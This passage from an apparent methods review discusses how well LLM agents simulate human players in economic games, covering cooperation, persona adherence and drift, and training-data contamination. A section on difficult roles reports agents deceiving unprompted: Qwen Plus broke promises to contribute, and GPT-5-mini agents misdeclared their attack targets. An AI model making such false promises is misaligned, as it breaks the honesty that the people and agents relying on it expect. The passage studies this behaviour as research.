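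Even if all these models behave alike in a simulated auction, they could still differ from people, so their agreement isn't enough to conclude that any of them will do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) collects fifteen comparisons between models and people, including one by Akata and colleagues (2025) on repeated games. In that study, GPT-4 and other models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma family. They did worse than people in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to choose the same event but each prefers a different one.

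*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) gives an example of this coordination failing. With randomness switched off, two copies of Qwen2.5-32B alternated between opera and football out of step, so they never matched in 50 rounds and earned nothing. With some randomness restored, they usually coordinated.

The gap in cooperation is real, but its size depends partly on the models' opponents, which were not the same for all of Affonso's models. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones such as GPT-5 Nano, played each other, themselves and a set of fixed strategies. Nine stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only the fixed strategies, once each. Opus cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% after its opponent had defected. If its opponents had cooperated half the time, it would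 have cooperated in roughly 49% of rounds, the average of those two rates. GPT-5 Nano hardly responded to its opponents and would have stayed near 1.5%.

Comparisons within the group of nine are fairer. GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4% of choices, Gemini 3 Pro in 56.2% and the four Claude models in 69.0 to 71.5%. All of these exceed the human average of about 37% in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but the people in those experiments played other people, while the models played ten rounds against a programmed strategy.

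### Whether more capable models are less like people

In the two-thirds beauty contest, a model can be too good at the game to stand in for people. Teo reports that Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) found that models played more strategically than the original participants, with guesses closer to the standard prediction of 0. In the ultimatum game, Kitadai and colleagues (2024) found that agents with greater reasoning ability moved towards the theoretical solution and away from the experimental results. Mozikov and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 resembled people in cooperation and bargaining games, while GPT-4 was closer to the perfectly rational player of theory. Teo drew these findings largely from abstracts and could extract few effect sizes, so the direction of the differences is better established than their size.

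This is compatible with the Qwen3 results in the money request game. Qwen3-4B's requests were off by an average of 0.637 × 9, or 5.7 points. Since people favour 17 and the highest possible request is 20, its requests must have been near the bottom of the range, even though asking for 20 guarantees 20. Its errors look like a failure to understand the game. A larger model that reasons a few steps ahead will look more human, and one that reasons further still may overshoot human play. Likeness to people would then rise with capability and later fall. None of these studies tested a wide enough range of models from one family to show both the rise and the fall, and Qwen3-32B may also have been trained on the published human results.

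Reasoning-trained models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, seem the most likely to overshoot. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that they cooperated less and did less to enforce norms. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reports that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) found reasoning-trained models free-riding in public goods games, keeping their own money while benefiting from what others contributed.

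Other results do not fit a simple link between reasoning and selfishness. Affonso ran two models with and without extended thinking against the same kinds of opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at nearly the same rate both ways (39.3% and 39.8%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5% of choices without extended thinking and 26.5% with it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested Llama-3-70B, which is not reasoning-trained, against a copy of itself. It cooperated in every round when asked for a one-word answer, but defected in nearly every round when told to think step by step first.

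Downes and colleagues suggest that reasoning moves a model towards whatever the stated payoffs reward. If so, reasoning will not always reduce cooperation. Suppose the opponent in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma cooperates first and then copies the agent's last move. An agent that always defects earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, while one that always cooperates earns 10 × 3 = 30. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last earns 32, so a purely selfish agent that reasons well would cooperate 90% of the time against this opponent. Researchers therefore cannot infer human-like generosity from a high cooperation rate or good reasoning from a low one.

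*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the claim that newer models are worse for groups. Six models wrote strategies as computer programs, under instructions to be either collective or exploitative, and the programs then played in groups of 4 to 256. In the public goods game, groups of exploitative strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 earned the lowest possible payoff. Groups of strategies from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash earned more only when most of the strategies had been written under collective instructions. Strategies from the older Mistral 7B earned about the same under either instruction.

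Mistral was steady because it did not follow the instruction. Willis and colleagues measured the gap between each model's collective and exploitative strategies. In the public goods game, the gap was 1.4 standard deviations for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.1 for Mistral 7B. The newer model was better at playing the assigned role, which was selfish. The comparison included no human players, so it cannot show which model is more like people.

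The pattern is also not uniform. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning-trained model, kept public goods payoffs high even when every strategy in the group was exploitative. In a later version of the study, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well in groups made up entirely of selfish strategies, unlike its predecessor. But the later version also changed the instruction from "exploitative" to "selfish", so the improvement may not be due to the model alone.

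### Assistants and base models

Most models available to researchers are instruction-tuned. Developers first trained them to predict text, then to follow instructions and be helpful. A base model has had only the first kind of training. People in experiments are often brief, inconsistent and unhelpful, so training a model as an assistant could make it less like them.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, tested this in conversations where one model plays a person asking another model for help. They found that models that were better assistants were worse at simulating users. A GPT-4o assistant solved 74.6% of coding and maths tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, but only 57.4% when a model trained on real users' messages did. GPT-4o had been too clear and cooperative as a user, which made the assistant look better than it was.

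Switching to a base model did not solve the problem. Naous and colleagues measured perplexity on real users' messages, where a lower score means better prediction. Given a summary of what each user wanted, the base version of Llama-3-8B scored 48.1 and the instruction-tuned version scored 21.4. The base model was better only as a starting point for further training on human conversations. These results concern how people write and don't show how a base model would behave in a game.

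### Where the extra cooperation comes from

Language models have tended to cooperate more than people since the early experiments. Teo cites a study by Brookins and DeBacker (2023) in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. A common explanation is that training a model to be a helpful assistant also makes it cooperative. If that were the only cause, a base model should cooperate less.

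Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found the opposite in Llama-3-8B, where instruction tuning restrained an existing tendency to cooperate. They used the logit lens, which estimates from a model's internal state after each layer what it would answer if processing stopped there. In the base model, the probability of cooperating climbed to about 0.99 and stayed high through the final layer. In the instruction-tuned version, it reached about 0.95 and then fell to 0.39 at the end.

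The evidence covers only one pair of models and one game, and the base model never played it. The readings also may not reliably predict how a model plays. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that, across models, the final reading matches behaviour under step-by-step reasoning, but their own results contradict this. Llama-3-70B had the highest final reading for cooperation, 0.82, yet it defected in nearly every round when it reasoned first.

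Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiments with wording are more persuasive, because the models played full games. They show that much of the extra cooperation by the three models tested was a response to the word "Cooperate". Asked for one-word answers, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B all cooperated in every round, even though the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff and stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Replacing "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" reduced average cooperation to 52%, 36% and 47%, respectively. In six new dilemmas with random payoffs and the same neutral labels, no model cooperated in more than 39% of choices.

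The most capable Claude models still cooperated about 70% of the time when Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters, so vocabulary cannot explain all of their cooperation. The large differences between developers' models, and between one developer's successive models, also suggest that later training can raise or lower cooperation a great deal. Affonso did not test base versions of these models, so the study cannot show how much each stage of training contributed.

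Downes and colleagues trace the cause to an earlier stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. In their view, a model learns to describe cooperation without ever having interests of its own at stake. Their pilot used 540 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. In one condition, each agent started with 50 units, lost 20 in each of eight periods and drew supplies from a shared store. To survive, it had to draw an average of at least (8 × 20 − 50) / 8, or 13.75, units per period. Between 22% and 32% of agents in each model family went bankrupt.

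Those agents' restraint helped nobody, because the program granted every request in full and one agent's withdrawals could not affect another's survival. Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents followed the prompt's story about sharing a limited resource and neglected the rules that determined their survival. They accept that the pilot cannot rule out other explanations. Some agents may have got the arithmetic wrong, as Nova's seem to have done when they increased their withdrawals too late.

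### Picking a model for a particular study

No model family, size or type of training is reliably closest to human behaviour, so the practical approach is to test candidates on the behaviour being studied. Qwen2.5-14B matched the average human offer in the ultimatum game but, unlike people, always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so success in one game is a poor reason to use a model in another. A researcher with human data from two conditions can use one to choose the model and the other to test it. Models trained on human choices also need to be tested on a condition that was not used in training.

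Running the final simulation on a second model from another developer costs little compared with recruiting people. If an effect disappears or changes sign, as the effect of shuffling opponents did between Gemma and Phi, it comes from the model rather than the situation. Even if the effect appears in both models, it could be an error they share, since they learned from much of the same text.

Researchers should report the exact model version, along with settings that are easy to overlook. Bin Tareaf ran four of the twelve models in compressed form and switched off the optional reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models, so another laboratory using a model of the same name could get different behaviour. The strongest models in Affonso's comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were all available by April 2026. Their results are not a safe guide to their successors, because cooperation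 changed so much between earlier versions. A researcher using a newer model should repeat the basic games before relying on it.

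## Checking that agents keep their assigned roles

Researchers usually give their agents roles, such as a trusting retiree, a cautious investor or a player who cares only about money. If the agents ignore these roles, a comparison between two kinds of people is really a comparison between two copies of the same model. An agent can sound like its character without acting like it, but most role-play benchmarks judge only how the text sounds, according to *AgentPersonaBench* (2026). A simulation also needs checks on what the agents do. It makes sense to run these checks in the order below, because an early failure makes later results hard to interpret.

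| Question | What to measure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent understand the role? | Its answers to questions about its goal and the rules | It misstates the goal, or can't work out which choice serves it |
| Does the role change its behaviour? | Its choices, compared with those of agents with no role or the opposite role | The choices are the same, or they differ where the role should not matter |
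| Do its actions match its stated beliefs? | Its predictions and reasons, compared with what it does | It expects older people to send more money, but sends less when playing one |
| Does the role last? | The same behaviour early and late in a run | It slips back to how the model behaves without a role |

### Understanding the role

A researcher can quiz an agent on the payoffs before the game starts. In the four-player public goods game, for example, the researcher can ask an agent told to maximise its own earnings what it would earn if the other three players each contributed 10 of their 20 tokens. It would earn 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 32 by contributing nothing and 0.4 × 50 = 20 by contributing everything. If the agent answers correctly and still contributes everything in the game, an arithmetic error doesn't explain why it departed from its role.

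An agent's correct answer about its role shows little about what it will do. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models personality questionnaires and behavioural tasks. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised the agreeableness it reported. In one task, the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. Research on people suggests that agreeable people are more likely to give way, but the persona had almost no effect on how often the models did.

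### Comparing with agents that have no role

The simplest test of a role is to run the same game without it. If agents told to be generous give away 40% of their money and agents with no assigned role also give away 40%, the role has not changed how much they give.

A stricter test adds a group of agents assigned the opposite role. The appendix to *MatrAIx* (2026) describes this design for ten behavioural attributes, using groups that differ systematically only in the attribute being tested. An agent assigned the opposite value passes only if its behaviour shows that value, so a model that behaves the same way in every role cannot pass in both groups. In *MatrAIx*, another language model judges the behaviour, but in an economic game a researcher can count moves instead.

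A check on whether an agent keeps its role has to measure the behavior that role calls for. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) told some poker agents to play a "tight-aggressive" style, which means playing few hands but betting strongly on them. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed a simple reference strategy in 55.5% of decisions with this persona and 53.1% with neither a persona nor a request for reasoning. Wang takes this as a small hint that the persona barely affected play. But an agent could change its style completely and still agree with the reference equally often. The share of hands it folds and how often it raises would be more direct evidence of its style.

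For roles that amount to a strategy, a classifier can do the checking. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers to recognise four strategies from a player's moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma:

- always cooperate
- always defect
- tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move
- win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move that paid well and changes one that did not

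The classifiers were used to describe agents' play, but a researcher could also assign an agent one of these strategies as a role and check whether the classifier recovers it. The opponent has to defect occasionally, because tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation produce the same moves against an opponent that always cooperates.

Giving the same persona to different models shows how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the persona. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, did this in 214 simulated social networks, rotating personas among five models. A classifier identified the underlying model from the wording of posts 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time, which was 14 times the rate expected by chance. The personas therefore affected the wording, but the model's style was much easier to detect. In networks with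 four models, the model explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post and the persona 5.6%. The personas all came from agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and may have been less distinct than descriptions of real people.

### Stated beliefs and behaviour in the trust game

The trust game makes it easy to compare beliefs with actions because the first player's decision is a single number. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) gave each agent $10 and asked how much it would send to the second player. Fifty personas described the senders' age, education, politics and other attributes, along with randomly assigned personality traits. The agents ran on Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all from 2024.

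The researchers first asked each model to predict how an attribute would affect behavior, for example by having it rank age groups from most to least trusting. They then ran the game and ranked the same groups by the average amount they sent. They compared the rankings with Spearman correlation, which is ordinary correlation applied to ranks.

When the question did not mention the game, the median correlation across nine attributes was 0.80 for Gemma and the smaller Llama, and 0.49 for the larger Llama. Explaining the rules first lowered the correlation to 0.40 for Gemma and the smaller Llama, and barely changed it for the larger Llama. When asked for predictions in dollars, the models also exaggerated how much some traits would matter. All three overestimated the share of variation that openness would explain by more than 50 percentage points.

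The individual correlations are rough. Citizenship has two groups, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1. With 50 personas, a few unusual senders can also reverse a ranking.

Mannekote and colleagues also tested whether a researcher can override a model's beliefs. Someone testing a theory may need a population in which older people are more generous, even if the model's default beliefs differ. The team put beliefs about each attribute into the prompt and measured how well the agents' behaviour followed them.

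| Beliefs in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with the model's own beliefs) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own beliefs | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered beliefs | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered beliefs | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Repeating a model's own beliefs back to it helped both Llama models act more consistently with them, but Gemma's behaviour stopped following its beliefs. No model closely followed altered beliefs, even when they differed only slightly from its own. A researcher who writes a theory into the prompt therefore can't assume the agents are acting on it.

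In a second experiment, agents predicted their own transfers over up to six rounds against a partner who returned a fixed $1, $3 or $5. For most combinations of model and partner, the errors grew as the agents predicted further ahead, so an agent's forecast is a poor substitute for running the simulation. The errors do not show that the agents are unlike people, because people also mispredict their own behaviour and the study had no human comparison.

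Other evidence suggests that beliefs about an opponent do guide actions. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) estimated these beliefs with a probe, a classifier applied to a model's internal state. In most of the repeated games, accurate beliefs were correlated with choosing the best action. Against tit-for-tat, the model was wrong about its opponent at the end of almost half the rounds, but it learned to reciprocate when it identified the strategy correctly. An agent that defects out of character may therefore have misjudged its opponent rather than ignored its role. Asking the agent what it expects the opponent to do next can help distinguish the two.

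### From reasoning to conclusion to action

In many simulations, researchers ask agents to explain their choices, but the explanations may not show why the agents acted. Wang used poker to test separately whether an agent's conclusion follows from its reasoning and whether its action follows from its conclusion. Poker suits this because a simple rule can turn a player's estimates into a decision. If the pot holds 50 chips and a call costs 10, calling breaks even when the player wins 10/60, or 16.7%, of the time.

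Each agent wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the break-even chance, a rule and its decision. The rule was to fold if the estimate was below break-even, raise if it was more than 5 percentage points above, and otherwise call. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning against a break-even chance of 16.7%. It restated the rule, which required a raise, but called because its hand had only "marginal strength".

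Haiku failed at the step from reasoning to conclusion. In 11.3% of its readable decisions, it estimated its chances reasonably well but broke the rule it had just restated. Nearly all of these decisions (99.5%) were too cautious. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning-trained model, made this kind of error in 3.1% of decisions. In a separate run, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut its rate from 13.9% to 6.8%. Errors in one direction are worrying for a simulation because they do not average out. If this also happens with personas, as Wang suggests it might, a researcher could assign bold roles, read bold reasoning and still get a cautious population.

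Agents' actions rarely differed from the decisions they stated on a labelled line. The mismatch rate was 0.7% for Haiku, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. A cruder program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" gave rates of 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. Most of these mismatches were parsing errors, because agents often mention several options before choosing one and the program picked up the wrong one.

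The low mismatch rates do not show that the agent's stated reasons produced its choice. The agent wrote its action shortly after its decision, in the same reply, so it had little more to do than copy a word. A better test is to change the circumstance the agent cites as its reason. If an agent says it defected because its neighbour did, the researcher can rerun the round with a neighbour who cooperated. If the agent still defects, its explanation is doubtful.

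### How long a role lasts

An agent may play its role well at first and then gradually lose it, which researchers call persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 1,200 conversations between a simulated student with ADHD and a friend. The students ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, the same four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54, without seeing the persona.

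Without any intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The researchers tried three kinds of correction, each of which the program inserted before the student's next reply and then removed:

| Correction | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder to follow the persona | 22–27% |
| The full persona text again | 35–38% |
| New instructions about the particular behaviours that had faded | 87% |

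Giving a reminder or repeating the persona only after signs of drift worked no better overall than doing so on a fixed schedule. The short reminders helped simulated students with severe symptoms but had no statistically significant effect on those with moderate symptoms. Leins and colleagues suggest that a generic reminder may be enough to restore a striking persona but too vague to restore a subtle one.

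The 87% figure probably overstates how well the targeted instructions worked. A monitoring model wrote them from the same item-by-item ratings that later measured success, so they directly addressed what was being scored. The four judges agreed very closely, but this does not show that they were measuring only drift. A real student who had already described a distracted morning might also show fewer symptoms later in the conversation. Only conversations with real students could show how much of the decline is unrealistic.

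In a game, drift is easy to confuse with a reasonable response to events. A trusting agent that stops sending money after several betrayals may still be in character. To help tell the two apart, a researcher can use a fixed opponent to present the same situation early and late in the run. The researcher can also give a fresh agent the same persona and a brief summary of the events so far. If the fresh agent keeps sending money and the original does not, the length of the history is a likely cause.

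### Liars, free riders and other difficult roles

People in experiments free-ride, bluff, bear grudges and make mistakes, so some simulated people must too. Training a model to be a helpful assistant may make it worse at playing these roles. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 fictional characters, and other language models deducted points for acting out of character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. When playing manipulative characters, the models were often openly aggressive instead of subtly scheming.

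The largest drop in score came with selfishness rather than malice, which is a problem for economic games, where selfish players are standard. But the drop was only 0.43 points, less than the 0.6 points the scoring formula deducts for a single minor inconsistency. Performance in fiction may also be a poor guide to performance in games. Newer models wrote effective exploitative strategies when Willis and colleagues asked for them.

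Language models may have more trouble playing someone who reasons badly than someone selfish. Leins and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues (2025) in which models told to act as struggling students still solved problems well. Researchers simulating confused or irrational people should therefore count the agents' mistakes, since an agent can sound confused and still choose the best option.

Agents also deceive each other without being told to. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested six models in public goods games with groups of five agents. Despite the title, they gave no agent the role of a liar and instructed every agent to maximise its own earnings. Qwen Plus contributed nothing in the basic game, which is the standard prediction for a player with that goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more cooperative, giving away half its tokens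 on average, and so arguably departed from its role.

When agents could send messages, Qwen promised to contribute and often did not. Its deception rate was about 21% both when punishments were public (everyone could see what the manager did) and when they were anonymous (the punished agent could not tell who was responsible). Claude, GPT-4o and Grok had deception rates of zero when punishments were public and 2.0 to 4.3% when they were anonymous. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that most models' honesty depends on the rules. The differences are small, though, and each setup had only five trials. Gemini's cooperation rate was 96% in one set of trials and 55.5% in another under apparently identical conditions, so a change of a few points could easily be chance.

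In their account of punishment, they credit managers with raising Grok's cooperation from 16% to 100%, but the groups with managers could also send messages. In groups without managers, messages alone raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5% to 95%.

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, placed 20 GPT-5-mini agents in a game about industry, armies and a shared environment. Each turn, an agent could declare whom, if anyone, it planned to attack next. When the prompt did not permit lying, 44% of declarations did not match the agent's next move. When it did, this rose to 65%, mainly because more agents attacked someone other than their declared target.

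The researchers counted every mismatch as a lie, which probably overstates the deception. The neighbours' armies had changed by the next turn, so an honest agent could have good reason to switch targets or call off an attack. The researchers also report that agents rarely promised peace and then attacked, doing so in only 0.4 to 2% of declarations. But that is a share of all declarations, including threats. If 4% of declarations promised peace and 1% of declarations were peace promises followed by an attack, agents would have broken a quarter of their peace promises.

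Deception in these two studies can't be attributed to an assigned role, because neither study assigned a deceptive one. The prompt clearly affects how much agents deceive. In the sustainability game, permission to lie left the payoffs unchanged but raised the mismatch rate by 21 percentage points, perhaps because it implied that lying was part of the game. The model also has an effect, since Qwen deceived far more than the others under the same instructions. The evidence that incentives matter is weaker, because hiding punishments had only a small effect and there were few trials.

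A clearer experiment would separately vary the assigned role, the payoff from lying and the permission to lie. It would also ask each agent for its private plan whenever the agent makes a public declaration. A declaration that contradicts the plan is deceptive, but an agent that later departs from its plan may only have changed its mind. Researchers would also need to have people play the same game, which neither study did, to tell whether agents lie as people do.

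### When following a persona makes an agent less human

A persona can affect behaviour too much as well as too little, because a trait explains only part of what a real person does. Suppose half the people in a trust game describe themselves as trusting. They send an average of $6 out of $10, and the others send an average of $4, with a standard deviation of $2 within each group. Being trusting explains 20% of the variation in the amounts sent. Agents that take their personas literally might send $10 if they are trusting and nothing if they are not. The overall average would still be $5, but the trait's effect would be five times too large and would explain all the variation. Agents that half ignored their personas and sent about $6 and $4 would be closer to the human group averages.

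Personas can also affect unrelated choices. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed a simulated user's attitude to risk and found that the user's choice of phone-case colour changed too. Even when the models were told that the user had no preference on the unrelated matter, changing the persona shifted that choice by more than 15 percentage points in 38 to 76% of 477 test scenarios, depending on the model. The models could correctly report that the user had no preference, so a quiz about the role would have missed this failure.

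Such spillover can distort an experiment's main result. When Ren and colleagues added irrelevant colour labels to investment funds, the estimated effect of risk preference changed by 25.5 percentage points. Specifying a definite colour preference nearly eliminated the spillover, but sometimes also weakened the effect of the risk persona. Researchers can reduce the bias by randomising labels and other incidental details across the options. The study did not compare the agents with people, and people who like risk may also slightly prefer bright colours. But an agent that should be indifferent to colour is not following its instructions if its choice of colour changes with its attitude to risk.

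How strongly a persona should affect behaviour depends on its purpose. If a researcher wants to know what a population of purely selfish players would do, the agents should follow that role completely. If the persona represents a kind of real person, its traits should affect behaviour about as much as they do in people.

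## Telling a response to payoffs from a remembered experiment

Many textbooks, papers and lecture notes describe the standard games, their theoretical solutions and how people played them in the laboratory. A model trained on that text may reproduce a human result because the text reported it. Researchers call it contamination when the training data contain the experiment or result that the simulation is meant to produce.

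Suppose an agent in the ultimatum game rejects an offer of 25 points out of 100. It may be weighing the money against the unfairness of the split, or it may be repeating the published finding that people reject low offers. The standard game cannot separate the two, but a researcher can do so by changing the payoffs, because only an agent that weighs the payoffs will adjust. Contamination is therefore most harmful when a simulation is meant to predict behaviour under conditions that nobody has tried with people.

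Prior knowledge can contaminate experiments on people too. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) point out in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcomes theory predicts.

Teo proposes that contamination pushes models toward a game's theoretical solution. On this account, people depart from the solution because their reasoning is limited, while a model playing a famous game retrieves only the solution. But several of the comparisons Teo collected don't fit. For example, GPT-3.5 was further from the theoretical solution than people were in two games, giving more in the dictator game and cooperating more in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The training text also contains human results and much advice about fairness, so a contaminated agent won't necessarily look more rational than people.

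Researchers have four main ways to test for contamination, and an agent can pass each of them for the wrong reason.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Removes the game's name, story and usual labels | The model may still recognise the payoffs |
| Recognition | Shows the model the instructions and asks what the experiment is | The model may know more than its answer shows |
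| Altered payoffs | Changes the payoffs so that the famous human result no longer pays | The agent may follow payoffs without resembling people |
| New game | Invents a game that the training text does not contain | The model may be drawing on a similar game |

### Renaming the game and asking about it

The easiest precaution is to rename the game and its moves. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, the prompt never named the game or mentioned prison, and the agents chose between blue and yellow. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced "Cooperate" with "Circle", cooperation dropped, which showed that their models had been responding to the word. If renaming doesn't change behaviour, the test shows little, because the model may still recognise the game by its structure. Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the labels, even with unusual characters,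 is unlikely to prevent this.

A researcher can also ask the model directly what an experiment is for. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) gave the instructions from 576 simulation studies to six recent models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to infer each simulation's purpose. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. The rate was about 95% for ultimatum and dictator games, 91% for public goods games, 77% for studies of cooperation and trust, and 63% for coordination games. An earlier pilot with models from the GPT-4o generation averaged 50.8%, and the study attributes the increase to greater capability. But the pilot covered only 39 papers, so some of the increase may come from the different mix of experiments.

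An agent can recognise an experiment without being influenced by it, but one of the study's own experiments, on balance theory, suggests that the influence can be large. The theory holds that relationships among three people settle into stable patterns, such as three mutual friends or two friends with a common enemy. When the prompt listed who liked whom, 60.7% of the groups ended up balanced, and agents often cited the theory by name in their reasoning. When agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, the figure was 34.4%. Recognition may not explain the whole difference, though, because an agent that does not know who is friends with whom will struggle to balance its friendships even if it tries.

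Bin Tareaf found no such influence. In SILICA, each model had to identify the games from their instructions, outside the simulation, and its success did not predict its behaviour on any measure. With only twelve models, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship, and it could not detect any effect of recognition in a game that every model recognised. SILICA also includes a more direct check, which compares the choices of agents whose prompt names the experiment with those of agents whose prompt does not.

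A correct answer is a reason to run further tests but not enough to reject a simulation, because the question itself may prompt the model to recall the literature when the game alone would not have.

### The dispute over the naming game

The most detailed argument about contamination concerns the naming game. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran it with 24 agents, paired at random, and ten letters to choose from. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each prompt listed the agent's last five interactions and described a game with one other player, without mentioning a population. The program shuffled the list of letters for every agent at every interaction.

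Populations of all four models, three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, settled on one letter. Matches were rare at first, several letters were about equally popular for a while, and then one took over. Populations also reached agreement with 200 agents and with all 26 letters to choose from.

The study's more surprising finding was collective bias. With only Q and M available, Llama-3.1-70B agents with empty memories chose M 50.8% of the time, which is too close to half to count as a preference. By an agent's third interaction, the figure was 56.3%. The shift came from how agents responded to their histories. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45.1% of the time. If the model treated the letters as interchangeable, those two figures would be equal. Such differences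 accumulated until the population favoured M. A researcher who checks only agents' first choices will miss this bias.

Barrie and Törnberg raised two objections. The first is that the simulation's code prunes an agent's list of names down to the one that has just matched. They argue that this pruning makes later matches on that name more likely, so it is trivial that the agents repeat it.

Their other objection is that the models have already learned from their training text how such games go. They showed each of 14 models the same rules ten times and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Agents would produce the same agreement whether they had negotiated a convention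 or were repeating what they had learned in training.

The same three researchers answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). They defend pruning as a standard part of the naming game, which is used to study how a population can end up with one name after pairs have settled on different ones. Pruning also treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why M beats Q.

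In their original measurements, the model chose M again 99.0% of the time after one match on M, and chose Q the other 1%. Q was evidently still available, so the repetition came largely from the model and not from the code.

A later experiment shows how much pruning can do on its own. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, left the language model a single decision. A speaker proposes a word from its list, and the listener's model answers yes or no. After a yes, the program cuts both lists down to that word. After a no, it adds the word to the listener's list if it is missing. Let π be the chance of a yes when the listener already has the word, and φ the chance when it does not. In an idealised population with two words left, agreement tends to grow if

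3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

A listener that never accepts an unfamiliar word (φ = 0) needs to accept familiar ones only a little more than a third of the time. This supports Barrie and Törnberg because it shows that the rule can turn fairly unreliable agents into an orderly population. But the rule is not enough if a listener ignores its list and says yes with the same probability p in both cases, because 3p − 2p − 1 = p − 1, which is never above zero.

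In practice, agreement was not guaranteed either. With the randomness setting near zero, a population of 150 Phi-3 agents had not agreed after 175,000 interactions. The wording of the prompt may partly explain this. Listeners had to answer whether to add the word to the list, so one that already had the word could sensibly answer no, and the program counted that as a failure to agree.

On recognition, the reply points out that the models had described a different game from the one they were in, because they assumed a single partner. Flint Ashery and colleagues asked eight models, five times each, whether they faced one player or a population, and every answer was one player. The advice to lock in the first successful choice suits a game with a single partner but would prevent a population from agreeing. If one pair settled on F, another settled on J, and all four agents kept their letter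 for good, the population would stay split.

A more flexible version of the advice would not produce agreement either. In Ashery and colleagues' data, agents nearly always repeated a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. If they did only this in the two-letter game, a pair that chose M and Q would swap letters, and the number of agents on each letter would never change. Agreement must therefore depend on how agents use older memories, or on their occasional departures from the pattern.

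*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) removed the rewards from the game, so the agents had no payoff rule to recognise, and GPT-4o agents still settled on a shared label. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaced the language model with a table giving the probability of each choice after each recent history. Populations simulated with the table closely matched those simulated with the model. A population can therefore agree without its agents having any idea of the population, but the table does not show where the model learned its responses.

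### Shuffling the list of names

Bin Tareaf's version of the naming game at first seemed to show that agents were not negotiating at all. Six models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest the program could detect one. Two agents choosing at random from ten names would match one time in ten, but for the five models with surviving records, agents matched in each of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list.

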